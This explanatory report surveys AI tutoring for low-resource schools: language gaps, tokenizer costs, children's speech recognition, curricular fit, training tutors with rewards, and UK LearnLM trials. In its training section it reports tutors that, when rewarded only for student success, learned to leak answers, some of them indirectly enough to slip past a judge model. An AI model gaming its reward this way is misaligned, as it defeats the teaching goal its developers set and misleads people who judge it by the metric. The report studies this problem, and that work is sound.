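The researchers defend short trials as a way to give schools timely answers while AI is changing quickly. Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3.0 Pro during this trial, so a trial lasting several years would mostly have evaluated outdated models. But Oxford MeasurEd could have tested the same students again a few months later without extending the programme, provided that the comparison classes had not started using Gemini. One teacher had already told students in those classes that they might get Gemini the next term.

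Fab AI's evaluators have since registered trials of Guided Learning in India. *Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning* (Valdes Aspillaga, 2026) describes tests at the beginning and end of the programme for the mathematics trial in grades 8 and 9. Google has not waited for evidence of lasting gains before expanding access to Guided Learning. *Google rolls out Guided Learning AI tool to schools worldwide* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company announced on 3 November 2026 that it was adding the tool to Google Classroom worldwide.

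## Tutoring in students' own languages and curricula

Companies train language models mostly on English text, so an AI tutor that teaches well in English may give worse hints in Telugu or Wolof, cost more to run, and misrecognize the speech of a child who answers aloud. Even if its Telugu is fluent, it may explain a method that the student's textbook doesn't use.

### Teaching tasks outside English

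*Multilingual Performance Biases of Large Language Models in Education* (Gupta, Pal Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) tested six language models on four teaching tasks in English, Hindi, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu, Ukrainian and Czech. The models included GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all of which now have successors.

In two of the tasks, a model received a multiple-choice mathematics question with a student's wrong answer. It had to pick the misconception behind the answer from a list of four, or pick the feedback that fitted it. In one question, a film starts at 8.50pm and lasts 2 hours and 52 minutes, and the student has to work out when it ends. The student answers 11.02pm, so the right feedback is a reminder that an hour has 60 minutes, not 100. In the tutoring task, the model had to lead a weaker model, playing a student, from a wrong solution to the right answer without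 revealing it. The last task was to grade translations.

Leaving out translation, the models averaged 70.9 percent in English, 67.4 in Arabic, 63.1 in Hindi, 55.3 in Czech and 49.7 in Telugu. The table shows the results for GPT-4o, which had the best average.

| GPT-4o | English | Hindi | Telugu | Czech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right misconception | 97.6% | 94.5% | 95.2% | 96.9% |
| Picked the right feedback | 53.4% | 48.7% | 45.2% | 49.9% |
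| Simulated student reached the answer | 96.0% | 95.0% | 77.5% | 65.5% |
| Tutor gave the answer away first | 2.5% | 8.5% | 40.5% | 32.5% |

GPT-4o diagnosed errors almost as well in Telugu as in English, but it was much worse at holding a conversation about them. It gave the answer away in 81 of 200 Telugu dialogues, compared with 5 of 200 in English. Gupta and colleagues combine the last two rows into one score, the harmonic mean of the success rate and the rate of success without giving the answer away. For Telugu, these rates are 77.5 and 77.5 − 40.5 = 37.0 percent:

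score = 2 × 77.5 × 37.0 ÷ (77.5 + 37.0) = 50.1

The English score is 94.7. A developer who tested only whether the model could spot mistakes would have found almost no difference between the languages.

Some of these gaps may come from the test itself. Gupta and colleagues used software to translate the misconception and feedback questions, and found the translations harder to follow than the English. In the tutoring task, the model playing the student may have failed to understand a good Telugu hint. The low Czech scores may be partly due to dialogues that kept switching between formal and informal speech, so a lack of training text may not explain every gap.

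### Gaps in African and Indian languages

The differences among African languages are larger. *The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) collects GPT-4o's scores from *AfroBench* (Ojo, Ogundepo and colleagues), a set of tests that covers 64 African languages. On grade-school word problems, GPT-4o got 75 percent right in Swahili, 65 percent in Yoruba, 49 percent in Amharic, 27 percent in Twi and 24 percent in Wolof. A tutor in Ghana running on GPT-4o would have got nearly three in four of these problems wrong in Twi.

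GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models probably do better. *The Token Tax* (2025) reports that models trained to reason step by step before answering narrow the gap between English and 16 African languages. But in the *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026), every model tested still did better in English than in African languages on average. Gemini 2.0 sorted texts by topic about as well in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic as in English, but sorting texts is much easier than explaining fractions.

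For India, *BhashaBench V1* (Devane, Nauman and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 29 models on exam questions and found better results in English than in Hindi in every subject area. The English set has more than twice as many questions as the Hindi set, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the gap. *L3Cube-IndicQuest v2* (Jain, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) translated the same 3,471 questions, drawn from school curricula and exam materials, into 19 Indian languages. A leading commercial model scored far higher than the models that anyone can download and run.

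A tutor that runs on a school's own computer should send students to a teacher when it is likely to be wrong, which requires a reliable estimate of its own confidence. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) tested this in 16 African languages with fairly small models. To keep its error rate as low as in English, a model could answer only 7.6 percent of the questions on a multiple-choice knowledge test and would have to leave the rest to a teacher.

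The main cause is a shortage of text. Gupta and colleagues report that in March 2025, English made up 42.8 percent of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages that developers use to train language models. Hindi, with about 600 million speakers, made up 0.20 percent, and Telugu made up 0.02 percent.

### What one sentence costs

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and companies usually charge per token. The program that splits text into tokens, called a tokenizer, learns common pieces mainly from English, so it tends to break other languages into more and smaller pieces.

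Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026), in *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*, compared tokenizers on 2,009 sentences that professionals had translated into the languages of India. The average English sentence took 26.09 tokens with the tokenizer OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. The same sentence took 1.57 times as many in Hindi and 5.01 times as many in Odia, which is spoken mainly in the state of Odisha. OpenAI charged $2 per million tokens written by GPT-5 mini in November 2026, so one average sentence in Odia cost:

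26.09 × 5.01 × $2 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.00026

The table compares this with other languages, and with the tokenizer of an Indian company, Sarvam AI.

| Language | Tokens per sentence, OpenAI | Cost of a million sentences | Tokens per sentence, Sarvam |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26 | $52 | 26 |
| Hindi | 41 | $82 | 35 |
| Odia | 131 | $261 | 38 |
| Santali | 358 | $716 | 48 |

One sentence costs almost nothing in any language, but 1,000 sentences a year for each of a million students would cost about $52,000 in English and $261,000 in Odia, not counting the tokens the model reads. At the same number of tokens per second, the Odia hint would also take five times as long to appear. The choice of model can affect cost more than the language does. Arimbur and colleagues calculate that GPT-4o costs 16 times as much as Sarvam's largest model for the same English conversation.

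Somide compares the number of tokens per word in African languages and English. With OpenAI's tokenizer, a Hausa word takes 1.35 times as many tokens as an English one, a Swahili word 1.54 times and an Amharic word 7.36 times. Somide treats these ratios as the relative cost of the same message, which is right only if both languages need the same number of words. Amharic often puts into one word what English says in several, so an Amharic sentence probably costs less than 7.36 times as much as its English equivalent, though still much more. With Google's Gemma 4 tokenizer, the Amharic ratio falls to 2.47.

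Models can perform poorly in languages that need few tokens and are therefore cheap to process. Wolof needs only 1.52 times as many tokens per word as English, yet GPT-4o averaged 37 percent on three tests in Wolof, compared with 59 percent in Amharic. Across 15 African languages, Somide found no significant correlation between token cost and accuracy. *A Multi-Word Tokenizer for 204 Languages That Needs Fewer Tokens Than GPT-4o's* (2026) describes a tokenizer that brings Hindi within 3 percent of the English token count. It would cut costs and delays once a company trained a model to use it, but it would not improve the model's Hindi.

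### Listening to children

Children who cannot yet read need a tutor they can talk to, but speech recognition works less well in some languages than in others. The usual measure of its accuracy is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. Keli, Sanogo and colleagues (2026), in *Nufo*, assembled 174 hours of speech in Ewe, a West African language with millions of speakers, but their best system still had a word error rate of 38 percent.

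Software has more trouble recognising children's speech than adults' because children's voices and pronunciation differ, according to *Building an ASR Solution for Training and Assessing Children's Reading* (2026), which describes an offline system for Bambara in Mali. Recordings of children are also expensive to collect. *Towards few-shot isolated word reading assessment* (2025) reports that software that can check whether a child has read a single word correctly exists in only a handful of well-resourced languages. *Automatically assessing oral narratives of Afrikaans and isiXhosa children* (2025) adapted an existing system using five minutes of children's speech per language. The adapted system's error rate, counted in letters instead of words, was 28 percent in Afrikaans and 34 percent in isiXhosa.

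The standard for a good transcript also depends on the task. Speech software for conversation is designed to transcribe what the speaker meant. If a child reads "horse" as "house", it may write "horse" because that fits the sentence, and the tutor will praise a mistake. In *ASR In Literacy*, Henkel, Burleigh and colleagues (2026) consider many systems good enough to transcribe a child retelling a story, where a few wrong words matter less.

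In India, *Vimarsha* (2026) finds that Amazon's speech service supports 10 of the country's 22 officially listed languages and Microsoft's supports 13, while Gemini 3 Pro supports all 22. But a service may support a language without being accurate in it. *Voice of India* (2026) reports average error rates ranging from about 4 percent in one district to 44 percent in another. The rates are lower in large cities than in places such as North Bihar, where many people speak Maithili or Bhojpuri. A state that tests a voice tutor in its capital could therefore badly overestimate how well it will work elsewhere.

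Many students also mix languages in one sentence. A child in Delhi might say "twelve ko three se divide karo", which is Hindi grammar with English numbers and an English verb. *Vaani Benchmark V1.0* (2026) notes that tests of speech recognition contain too little of such speech and are inconsistent about which alphabet they use for it. So a system that scores well on pure Hindi may fail in an ordinary classroom. In Kenya, the developers of Nyansapo AI, a reading app, train it on recordings of local children, including their mixed-language speech, according to Talk Africa.

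### When a student cannot follow the hint

When guardrails make a tutor give hints instead of answers, students need to understand more of its language. A student who reads little English can still copy "x = 4", but cannot use the hint "What happens if you subtract 3 from both sides?" They will probably guess or ask for the answer. The guardrails may then fail too, as they did when GPT-4o tutored in Telugu. Engagement metrics would not reveal the problem, because confused students may send as many messages as curious ones.

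Poor language fit can also distort the test. Suppose students know the mathematics for 80 percent of the questions but understand the English in only 60 percent of them. If the two are unrelated, they will score 0.8 × 0.6 = 48 percent. If a tutor teaches them no mathematics, but reading its messages raises their understanding of the English to 75 percent, their score will rise to 60 percent. Researchers would then record a 12-point gain in mathematics. A test in English can also understate what students learned from a tutor that taught mathematics well in Hausa. Researchers can check for both problems by giving some questions in both languages, or as calculations without words.

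*How Is AI Disrupting Teachers' Roles in Low- and Middle-Income Countries?* (Adam and Lester, 2026) points out that many schools teach in a colonial or national language that children do not speak at home. A tutor that uses the classroom language may therefore not use the students' own. Children in Kwale, on the Kenyan coast, speak Digo, Duruma or Kamba as well as Kiswahili, so even a tutor in Kiswahili would teach some students in their second language. Working in pairs may help, as it seems to have done for weak readers in Port Loko.

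Deaf students may face an even wider gap, because a sign language has its own grammar and written English may be a second language for them. Adam and Lester describe a tool from Maseno University in Kenya that translates spoken English into Kenyan Sign Language, performed by an animated figure. Its developers collected 20,000 signed sentences with help from 48 deaf educators and 400 deaf learners. The tool can help a student follow a lesson, but tutoring also requires software that can interpret what the student signs back. The Kenyan company Signvrse is working on translation in both directions. Neither project has shown gains in learning.

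### Cultural and curricular fit

One problem in Gupta and colleagues' tutoring test is to work out how far Sophia can drive on a 12-gallon tank if 4 gallons take her 100 miles. Even a complete Telugu translation could still contain an unfamiliar name, a road trip, and units that Indian schools do not use.

Cultural fit covers the people, places, food and customs in examples, such as the name and the road trip. Curricular fit covers units, the order of topics, exam formats and the methods students have to show. A tutor that writes one hundred thousand as 100,000 may confuse an Indian student whose textbook writes 1,00,000. A student who solves an equation by a correct method that isn't in the syllabus may lose marks for the working.

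*Assessing the Pedagogical Readiness of Large Language Models as AI Tutors* (Acharya, Bharati and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on science and mathematics questions from Nepal's textbooks for grades 5 to 10. People who knew the curriculum judged each answer on criteria including correctness, clarity and relevance to Nepal.

| | Failed on clarity | Failed on local relevance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9% | 2% |
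| Claude Sonnet 4 | 9% | 5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 10% | 10% |
| Kimi K2 | 22% | 20% |

Kimi K2 gave examples that failed on relevance in 39 percent of its fifth-grade mathematics answers, often because they involved things like US dollars or Western holidays. For the two best models, though, unclear explanations were a bigger problem than foreign examples. Some questions explicitly asked for local content, such as an explanation of photosynthesis using plants from Nepal's Terai region, which made relevance easier to achieve. The criteria did not cover whether an answer used the textbook's method or prepared students for the format of the exam.

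The World Bank's blog post *The future is Africa* goes further, and too far, in arguing that an AI tool has already failed if it builds a lesson for rural Tanzania around pizza instead of chapati. A student who has never eaten pizza may still understand a circle cut into eight slices, and the graders in Nepal did not measure whether local examples helped students learn.

The evidence that matching tutoring to the curriculum affects exam marks is somewhat better. School marks rose after the Copilot sessions in Benin City, which followed the syllabus, but not after Mindspark's sessions in Rajasthan, which used exercises from lower grades. However, the two programmes differed in many other ways.

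Adam and Lester also report gains of 0.53 SD for EIDU in Kenyan pre-primary schools and 0.35 SD for Chimple in first-grade mathematics in India. Both apps follow national curricula, but each trial tested a whole product, so neither shows how much following the curriculum contributed.

A direct test would give some students a localised tutor and others a generic version of the same tutor, but the trials in Ghana, Benin City and Port Loko did not do this. *Simulating Student-Tutor Interactions with LLMs for Multilingual Math Feedback* (2025) compared hints in English with hints in other languages, but it used language models as the students. English hints usually improved their answers most, though hints in the student's language sometimes did as well or better. This is weak evidence about children, because a model trained mostly on English text will make good use of English hints, while a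 twelve-year-old in a Telugu-speaking village may benefit more from hints in Telugu.

### Ways to adapt a tutor

The simplest remedy is translation. Software translates a student's Twi message into English, the model replies in English, and the software translates the reply back into Twi. This uses the model's strongest language, but each translation can introduce errors. If each preserves the meaning 90 percent of the time, both do so only 81 percent of the time. Developers can at least keep their hidden instructions in English. Gupta and colleagues found that, on tasks other than tutoring, models averaged 71.6 percent with English instructions and 66.2 percent with translated ones.

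Translation alone does not adapt AI-generated stories to local culture, as the Malian project RobotsMali shows. According to Adam and Lester, its team first asked ChatGPT for children's stories in Bambara and got unreadable text. The team then had stories generated in English and French and translated into Bambara. The language improved, but the stories were still "heavily Eurocentric" until human editors adapted them. The project produced more than 180 books this way, at a fraction of the usual cost.

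Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on chosen examples, can improve translation. On a measure of overlap with human translations, a small model fine-tuned in *The African Languages Lab* (2025) scored 46.8 for translation involving Twi, while Google Translate scored 31.5. But general models sometimes do better than specialised ones. Jain and colleagues found that Gemma 4, a general model from Google, beat a similar-sized Sarvam model built for Indian languages in every Indian language they tested. In *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), models with extra training in African languages were worse language tutors than the general models they came from. Its developers suggest that the extra training did not match the task of teaching African languages to English speakers.

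To match the local curriculum, developers often use retrieval, in which software finds relevant passages in an approved textbook and gives them to the model with the student's question. *Gurukul AI* (2026) combines retrieval with a model fine-tuned on 18,720 questions and answers from India's national textbooks, in English and Hindi. Its developers tested it on 700 questions and collected feedback from 40 students, which shows whether the answers are accurate and whether students like them, but not whether students learn from them. *Can AI strengthen foundational learning in African classrooms?* (2026) describes a WhatsApp assistant for bilingual teaching that the research organisation IDinsight has built in Senegal, which draws on material approved by the education ministry. Retrieval can supply the right units and methods, but it does not make a model better at writing Wolof.

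Teachers can also write local knowledge into the prompts. The trials in Turkey and Benin City used such prompts but did not measure their effect separately.

Voice-based tools have some of the more encouraging results. Google's Read Along app listens to children read and corrects their pronunciation. Adam and Lester cite an independent assessment of more than 3,500 students in India, in which 40.6 percent of children with the app moved up at least one level of fluency in Hindi, compared with 19 percent of those without it. In Marathi, the shares were 20 and 9.2 percent. IDinsight describes another tool, PadhAI, which was trained on children's voices, works offline and assigns the right Hindi reading level 95 percent of the time. Tools in more languages may follow, since the African Next Voices project has collected over 9,000 hours of speech, according to ADEA's *How artificial intelligence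 is shaping foundational learning assessments in Africa*.

### Whether to tutor in English

Supporters of English-medium tutoring can point out that many students will take their exams in English and need it for university or work. Tutoring in English lets them practice the language along with the subject. An AI tutor is also likely to teach better in English, and a student who reads English reasonably well gains little from a Telugu version that keeps giving away answers.

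The opposing argument is that a child who has to work out the English before starting on fractions learns less about fractions. English tutoring may also prolong the shortage of African-language data that made English the better choice. In *Where Are We?*, Adebara, Toyin and colleagues trace the poor performance of models in African languages partly to policies that have long favoured foreign languages, leaving little text in African ones. If students write to their tutors only in English, developers will collect more English text and still have little Hausa or Wolof to train models on.

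The best language for a tutor probably depends on the student's age and the subject. A seven-year-old learning to read needs a tutor in a language she speaks, while a sixteen-year-old preparing for an exam in English needs English. Many students in between could use explanations in their home language that also introduce the English terms they will meet in the exam, such as "numerator". Before choosing, a school can give a class the same ten mathematics problems in both languages. If students solve many more in their home language, an English-only tutor will probably slow their progress in mathematics.

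## Training a language model to teach rather than answer

GPT-4o was supposed to withhold answers in its Telugu tutoring dialogues, but it gave them away in about 40 percent. Instructions in a prompt have to overcome habits the model acquired in training. Developers can also change the training itself to reward good teaching. Researchers have tried rewards based on expert ratings, simulated students and predictions of a student's next answer, all of which are proxies for what the student can do alone weeks later.

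### Why approval favours answers

A language model first learns to continue text, and developers then train it to reply in ways people like. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare replies to the same message and pick the better one. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices. The developers then adjust the language model to write replies that the reward model scores more highly.

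Raters judge a reply within minutes. If a student asks how to solve an equation, a complete and correct solution looks more helpful than a question in return, and the rater never sees the student's exam a month later. User ratings have the same weakness, since a student with homework due tomorrow has good reason to prefer the solution. Google's *LearnLM* (2024) describes the result: today's systems are "tuned to present information by default".

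Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, had ordinary models tutor a simulated student through mathematics problems. GPT-4o revealed the solution in 35 percent of conversations, even when prompted to behave like a tutor. Qwen2.5-72B, which anyone can download, did so in 61 percent. The test does not show how much of this tendency comes from training on raters' approval, because models also learn from textbooks and web pages that give full worked solutions.

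### Two replies to one mistake

An invented example shows how the choice of reward changes what a tutor learns. A student solving 3(x + 2) = 18 multiplies only the x by 3, writes 3x + 2 = 18 and gets x = 5⅓. In reply A, the tutor explains that the student needs to multiply the 2 as well, so 3x + 6 = 18 and x = 4. In reply B, the tutor asks the student to put x = 1 into both 3(x + 2) and 3x + 2, which gives 9 and 5, and to explain why the results differ.

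| | Reply A (solution) | Reply B (question) |
|---|---|---|
| Students who rate the reply as helpful | 90% | 60% |
| Students who then solve the same equation | 95% | 70% |
| Students who solve a similar equation alone a week later | 40% | 55% |

Rewarding a tutor for approval trains it to give students the answer to an equation, such as x = 4. Rewarding it when students solve that same equation has the same effect, because they can copy the answer. Only a reward for students' success a week later favours teaching them how to solve it.

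Even that reward can hurt some students. Suppose 80 percent of them have expanded brackets before and 20 percent have not. Among the experienced students, 44 percent succeed a week after reply A and 66 percent after reply B. Among the beginners, 24 percent succeed after A and 11 percent after B, because the question makes no sense to them. These rates produce the averages in the table. A tutor that cannot tell the two groups apart will learn to give everyone B, which cuts the beginners' success rate by more than half compared with A.

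A tutor with access to each student's history could give A to the beginners and B to the others, for an average of 57.6 percent. That is less than 3 points higher than giving everyone B, so a developer who looked only at the average might not notice that B was worse for the beginners.

A reward for later success also takes a week to arrive, and a student may exchange dozens of messages with the tutor before the test, so it is hard to tell which of them helped. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained their tutor on 10,000 problems with eight conversations for each, or 80,000 conversations per pass through the set. No school could supply that many conversations, each followed by a delayed test, every time a developer changed the model.

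### Expert ratings in LearnLM

Google's first attempts to train a tutor used recorded tutoring and artificial dialogues. Contractors posing as students produced data too noisy for training, according to *TeachLM* (2025), so the team relied on artificial dialogues that education experts had helped design. It then gave up on a single definition of good teaching, because schools and companies had said that the right behaviour depends on the age group, subject and culture. Above all, they wanted a model that would keep following a teacher's instructions, such as not giving away the answer, even when a student tried to get around them.

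The 2024 version of LearnLM therefore learned to follow teaching instructions, in three steps:

1. The team collected example conversations, each starting with an instruction that described the teaching in that conversation. The model learned to imitate the tutor's messages. Vague instructions made the training worse, because the model learned to ignore them.
2. Raters compared the model's replies according to how well they followed the instruction. The team trained a reward model on these ratings and used it to adjust LearnLM. This worked much better than imitation alone.
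3. The team mixed the teaching data into the ordinary training data for Gemini, so that the model would not lose its other abilities. Some of the improvements went into Gemini 2.0.

The raters in this method still approve or disapprove of a reply, but they judge how well it teaches. Because of the mixed training, the model teaches mainly when instructed to, so a student who opens the ordinary chatbot and types a homework question will probably still get an answer.

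To evaluate LearnLM, the team had more than 160 educators play learners in 49 scenarios. Other educators read pairs of transcripts and rated on a seven-point scale which tutor was better. On average, they preferred LearnLM by 31 percent over GPT-4o, 11 percent over Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 13 percent over the version of Gemini that Google built it from. These percentages measure the strength of the raters' preference, not the share of raters who preferred LearnLM.

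The educators who played confused learners already knew the mathematics, so the ratings can show that LearnLM's conversations look like good teaching, but not that anyone learned from them. The same limit applies to *Evaluating Gemini in an arena for learning* (2025), in which educators compared a newer Gemini with its competitors and one mathematics expert called Gemini "a million per cent better" than GPT-4o.

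### Reinforcement learning against a simulated student

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues did without human raters. Their tutor is Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and their student is another small model, Llama 3.1 8B. The training repeats this procedure:

1. The student model gets a mathematics problem that it can sometimes solve but usually cannot. In half of the conversations it attempts the problem first, and in the rest the tutor begins.
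2. The two models exchange up to 16 messages.
3. The student model answers the problem several times. The share of correct answers is the success score, r_sol.
4. A judge model checks the whole conversation for leaked answers and unhelpful teaching. The teaching score, r_ped, is 1 if every check accepts the conversation and 0 if any check rejects it.
5. The software compares eight conversations about the same problem and adjusts the tutor to make the messages in the better ones more likely.

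The reward for a conversation is:

reward = r_sol + (r_ped − 1) × λ

The penalty λ applies only when the judge rejects the conversation. Suppose the student model is right 95 percent of the time after the tutor gives away the answer and 60 percent of the time after the tutor gives hints. With no penalty, giving away the answer earns a reward of 0.95 and hints earn 0.60, so the tutor learns to give away the answer. With λ = 0.5, giving away the answer earns 0.45 and hints still earn 0.60. Giving away the answer earns a higher reward than hints only if it raises the success score by more than λ.

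The table shows the results on 500 new problems. The gain is the increase in the student model's success rate, in percentage points, from before the conversation to after it.

| Tutor | Gain | Conversations with a leaked solution |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| Trained, λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| Trained, λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| Trained, λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| Trained, λ = 1 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
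| Trained, λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |
| GPT-4o with a tutoring prompt | 33.1 | 35.2% |
| LearnLM 2.0 Flash | 4.3 | 0.9% |

Training for success alone raised the rate of leaks from 29 to 90 percent. Some leaks were indirect, such as asking the student for 2 + 3 when the answer was 5. A developer who looked only at the gain would have chosen this version as the best of the trained tutors. Adding the penalty reduced both the leaks and the gain, though not steadily. With λ = 1, a conversation with a leak can never score higher than an accepted one, yet the tutor still leaked in 18 percent of cases, possibly because a different judge model scored the final test.

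LearnLM rarely gave away answers, but it did little to help this student. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues suggest that its training penalises giving away answers too heavily for students who need direct guidance. The comparison is somewhat unfair to LearnLM, because the small tutor had been trained with the same student model on the same kind of problem.

The larger difficulty is that the reward measures what psychologists call performance, not learning. The student model answers the same problem it has just discussed, with access to the whole conversation. Training changes only the tutor, so the student model retains nothing once the conversation ends. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that a delayed test on new problems would be the proper measure, and that they have not tried the tutor with real students.

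Training can also make a tutor worse at mathematics, and a tutor that miscalculates gives wrong hints. Most of the trained versions' scores on general tests barely changed. But on one tutoring benchmark, the version with λ = 0.75 solved 79 percent of the problems, down from 87 percent before training.

### Training on the predicted next answer

Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, scored single replies instead of whole conversations. For each point in a dialogue, they collected possible next messages from human tutors and three language models. They gave each message this score:

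score = λy + (1 − λ)r

Here y is the predicted chance that the student's next answer will be correct, and r is GPT-4o's rating of the message's teaching quality, scaled from 0 to 1. λ is a weight here, unlike the penalty in the previous formula, and they set it at 0.5. When two messages' scores differed by more than 0.1, they used the pair as an example of a better and a worse reply. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer the better replies, using direct preference optimisation.

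One dialogue concerns Chloe, who buys strawberries at $50 a dozen and sells them at $30 for half a dozen. The student has forgotten to subtract what the strawberries cost. GPT-4o's reply works out the profit of $5 on half a dozen and asks the student to redo the total. The trained tutor asks how much Chloe paid for half a dozen, adding, "how much is $50 divided by 2?" Both replies got full marks for teaching, and the predicted chances of a correct answer were 0.59 and 0.84. The scores are:

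GPT-4o: 0.5 × 0.59 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.795

Trained tutor: 0.5 × 0.84 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.92

The trained tutor does better mainly because its question is easier. Scarlatos and colleagues found the same pattern across their tests and see it as a strength, since a struggling student can make progress through small, concrete tasks. But a reward for the next answer does not train a tutor to make the tasks harder again. In the equation example, a tutor could ask "What is 3 × 2?" and almost every student would answer correctly without learning when to multiply. The teaching score is meant to prevent this, but GPT-4o also gave full marks to its own reply, even though Scarlatos and colleagues criticise that reply for supplying half of the solution.

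Across the test dialogues, the trained tutor's average predicted success was 0.65, compared with 0.49 for GPT-4o and 0.45 for human tutors. The prediction model is only moderately reliable. Given one message that led to a correct answer and one that did not, it scores the first higher 76 percent of the time. No child took part at any stage, because the dialogues were between paid workers acting as tutors and GPT-3.5 playing a student.

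Two university students also ranked replies by how likely each was to produce a correct answer. On average they preferred the trained tutor, but their rankings barely agreed, with a correlation of 0.06 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Two volunteers are weak evidence of how experienced teachers would judge the replies. Still, if people who read a transcript cannot agree on which reply will work, their ratings may be a poor guide to what students learn.

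### What simulated students leave out

Real students get hungry, lose their place and forget last week's lesson, but a language model playing a student does not. It can read a long hint as easily as a short one, which many students in Port Loko could not. It keeps answering until the conversation ends, so a tutor isn't penalized for asking ten questions in a row, which would make a thirteen-year-old give up. Its mistakes may also differ from children's. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues used only one student model, so a tutor could learn methods that suit that model but few real students.

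Developers could make the simulation more realistic by having some simulated students quit after several unhelpful replies, or by testing them on a new problem without the conversation in view. They would then need data on when real children quit and what they forget, and little of it exists for schools in Ghana or Sierra Leone.

If the judge penalises every complete solution as a leak, it also penalises the worked example that a beginner may need. Withholding answers does not guarantee learning either. Contractor and Reyes summarise a trial by Franco and others in which students had unrestricted AI, guided AI or no AI. On a later exam without AI, neither AI group differed detectably from the no-AI group. The estimate for guided AI was 0.12 SD below the no-AI group, and students with AI had attempted fewer practice questions.

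### Choosing the next problem in Taipei

A tutor can also learn which problem to set. The Taipei programming trial tested this by comparing an adaptive order of problems with a fixed one. The adaptive algorithm describes each student with three numbers: starting skill, the highest skill the student could reach in the module, and learning speed. Nobody can observe these directly, so the algorithm assigns a probability to each of many possible combinations.

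After every problem, a language model assesses the student's attempts and chat, and the algorithm raises the probability of combinations that fit this evidence. It then simulates many sequences of future problems at four levels of difficulty and picks the sequence that should raise the student's skill most. It sets only the first problem in that sequence and repeats the process once the student has solved it.

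This planner relies on a simulated student too, but the researchers calibrated it with data from a pilot course and tested it on real students. The 0.15 SD gain on the written exam, which students took without AI, has a margin of error from about 0.02 to 0.28 SD. Students who described themselves as beginners or new to Python gained 0.215 SD, while those with more experience gained almost nothing (0.008 SD). The Hechinger Report notes that all the students had volunteered, so less motivated classes might respond differently.

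The two groups completed nearly the same number of problems, so a count of finished exercises would have missed the benefit that appeared on the exam. Chung and colleagues attribute almost all of the gain to more time on the platform and more attempts at each problem. The lottery did not assign time or attempts, so this explanation is less certain than the gain itself. It is plausible because students had to solve each problem themselves before moving on, so extra time probably meant more practice.

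Harder problems alone would probably not have had the same effect. In the pilot, where the researchers assigned difficulty at random, harder problems seemed to help only students who already knew some Python. That analysis included just 28 students. The exam came at the end of the course, so it does not show how much students remembered later.

### LearnLM in five UK schools

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) describes a trial of LearnLM that Google and the mathematics platform Eedi ran with 165 students aged 13 to 15 in May and June 2025. Students got help whenever they missed the first question on a topic. The researchers randomly assigned 91 students to prewritten hints and 74 to live tutoring by text chat. They also randomly assigned each tutoring session to either a human tutor or LearnLM. Human tutors checked every message that LearnLM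 drafted before the student saw it.

Eedi writes its multiple-choice questions so that each wrong option matches a known misconception. LearnLM's prompt included the question, the student's wrong answer and an explanation of the likely misconception. The prompt therefore contained much of the information that Turkish teachers had written by hand into their tutor's prompt.

| Correct answers | Prewritten hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with a human supervisor |
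|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, second try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| First question on the next topic | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

Students tutored by LearnLM outperformed those given hints by almost 28 points when they retried the same question, but by 10 points on the next topic. With human tutors, the lead over hints fell from about 26 points to less than 5. A developer who rewarded a tutor for getting students to correct their mistakes would have greatly overestimated how much the help carried over to new problems.

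The 5.5-point difference between LearnLM and human tutors could be due to chance, since its interval runs from −1.4 to 12.4 points. The researchers put the probability that LearnLM was better at 93.6 percent. Eedi's Bibi Groot discussed the result on the Mr Barton Maths Podcast, and the episode summary suggests that LearnLM kept asking questions while human tutors, pressed for time, cut students' thinking short. By contrast, the Cambridge University Press & Assessment study *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts* reports that AI teaching was fast and largely accurate but less effective than one-to-one human tuition.

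The supervisors approved 76.4 percent of LearnLM's messages with at most two characters changed, and a later review of 3,617 drafts found five factual errors and nothing harmful. But 44.3 percent of the supervisors' edits corrected the pace, usually because LearnLM kept questioning a student who had run out of patience. One tutor described students who had the right answer, faced another question about it and asked, "Can I go now?" The results therefore reflect both LearnLM's persistent questions and the supervisors' judgment about when to stop them, without which more students might have given up.

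The supervisors came from a pool of 17 qualified teachers, which few low-resource schools could match. The trial had no group using an ordinary chatbot, so it cannot show whether LearnLM's special training made a difference. The Gemini trial in Sierra Leone, which found a gain of 0.26 SD on a test taken without AI, also lacked this comparison. The UK trial could not measure the effect of months of either human or AI help, because students could switch between the two from one session to the next.

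### Larger trials

Eedi and Google DeepMind began a second trial in spring 2026. According to Eedi's *Launched*, it involved 1,525 students in ten UK schools, who would take STAR Maths, an independent test, after 12 weeks. Each student stayed in one of four groups for the whole trial:

- prewritten practice and videos
- an AI tutor that knew only the current question, answer and misconception
- an AI tutor that also knew the student's history
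- a human tutor without AI

Eedi promised results in summer 2026, but none appear to be public. The comparison between the two AI tutors tests whether knowing a student's past helps a tutor decide how much to reveal, as it would in the equation example. The comparison may be too small to detect a modest benefit. The AEA RCT Registry's *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026) gives a 59 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 SD with a planned sample of 1,200. Human tutors again reviewed every AI message, so the trial cannot show how the AI performs alone.

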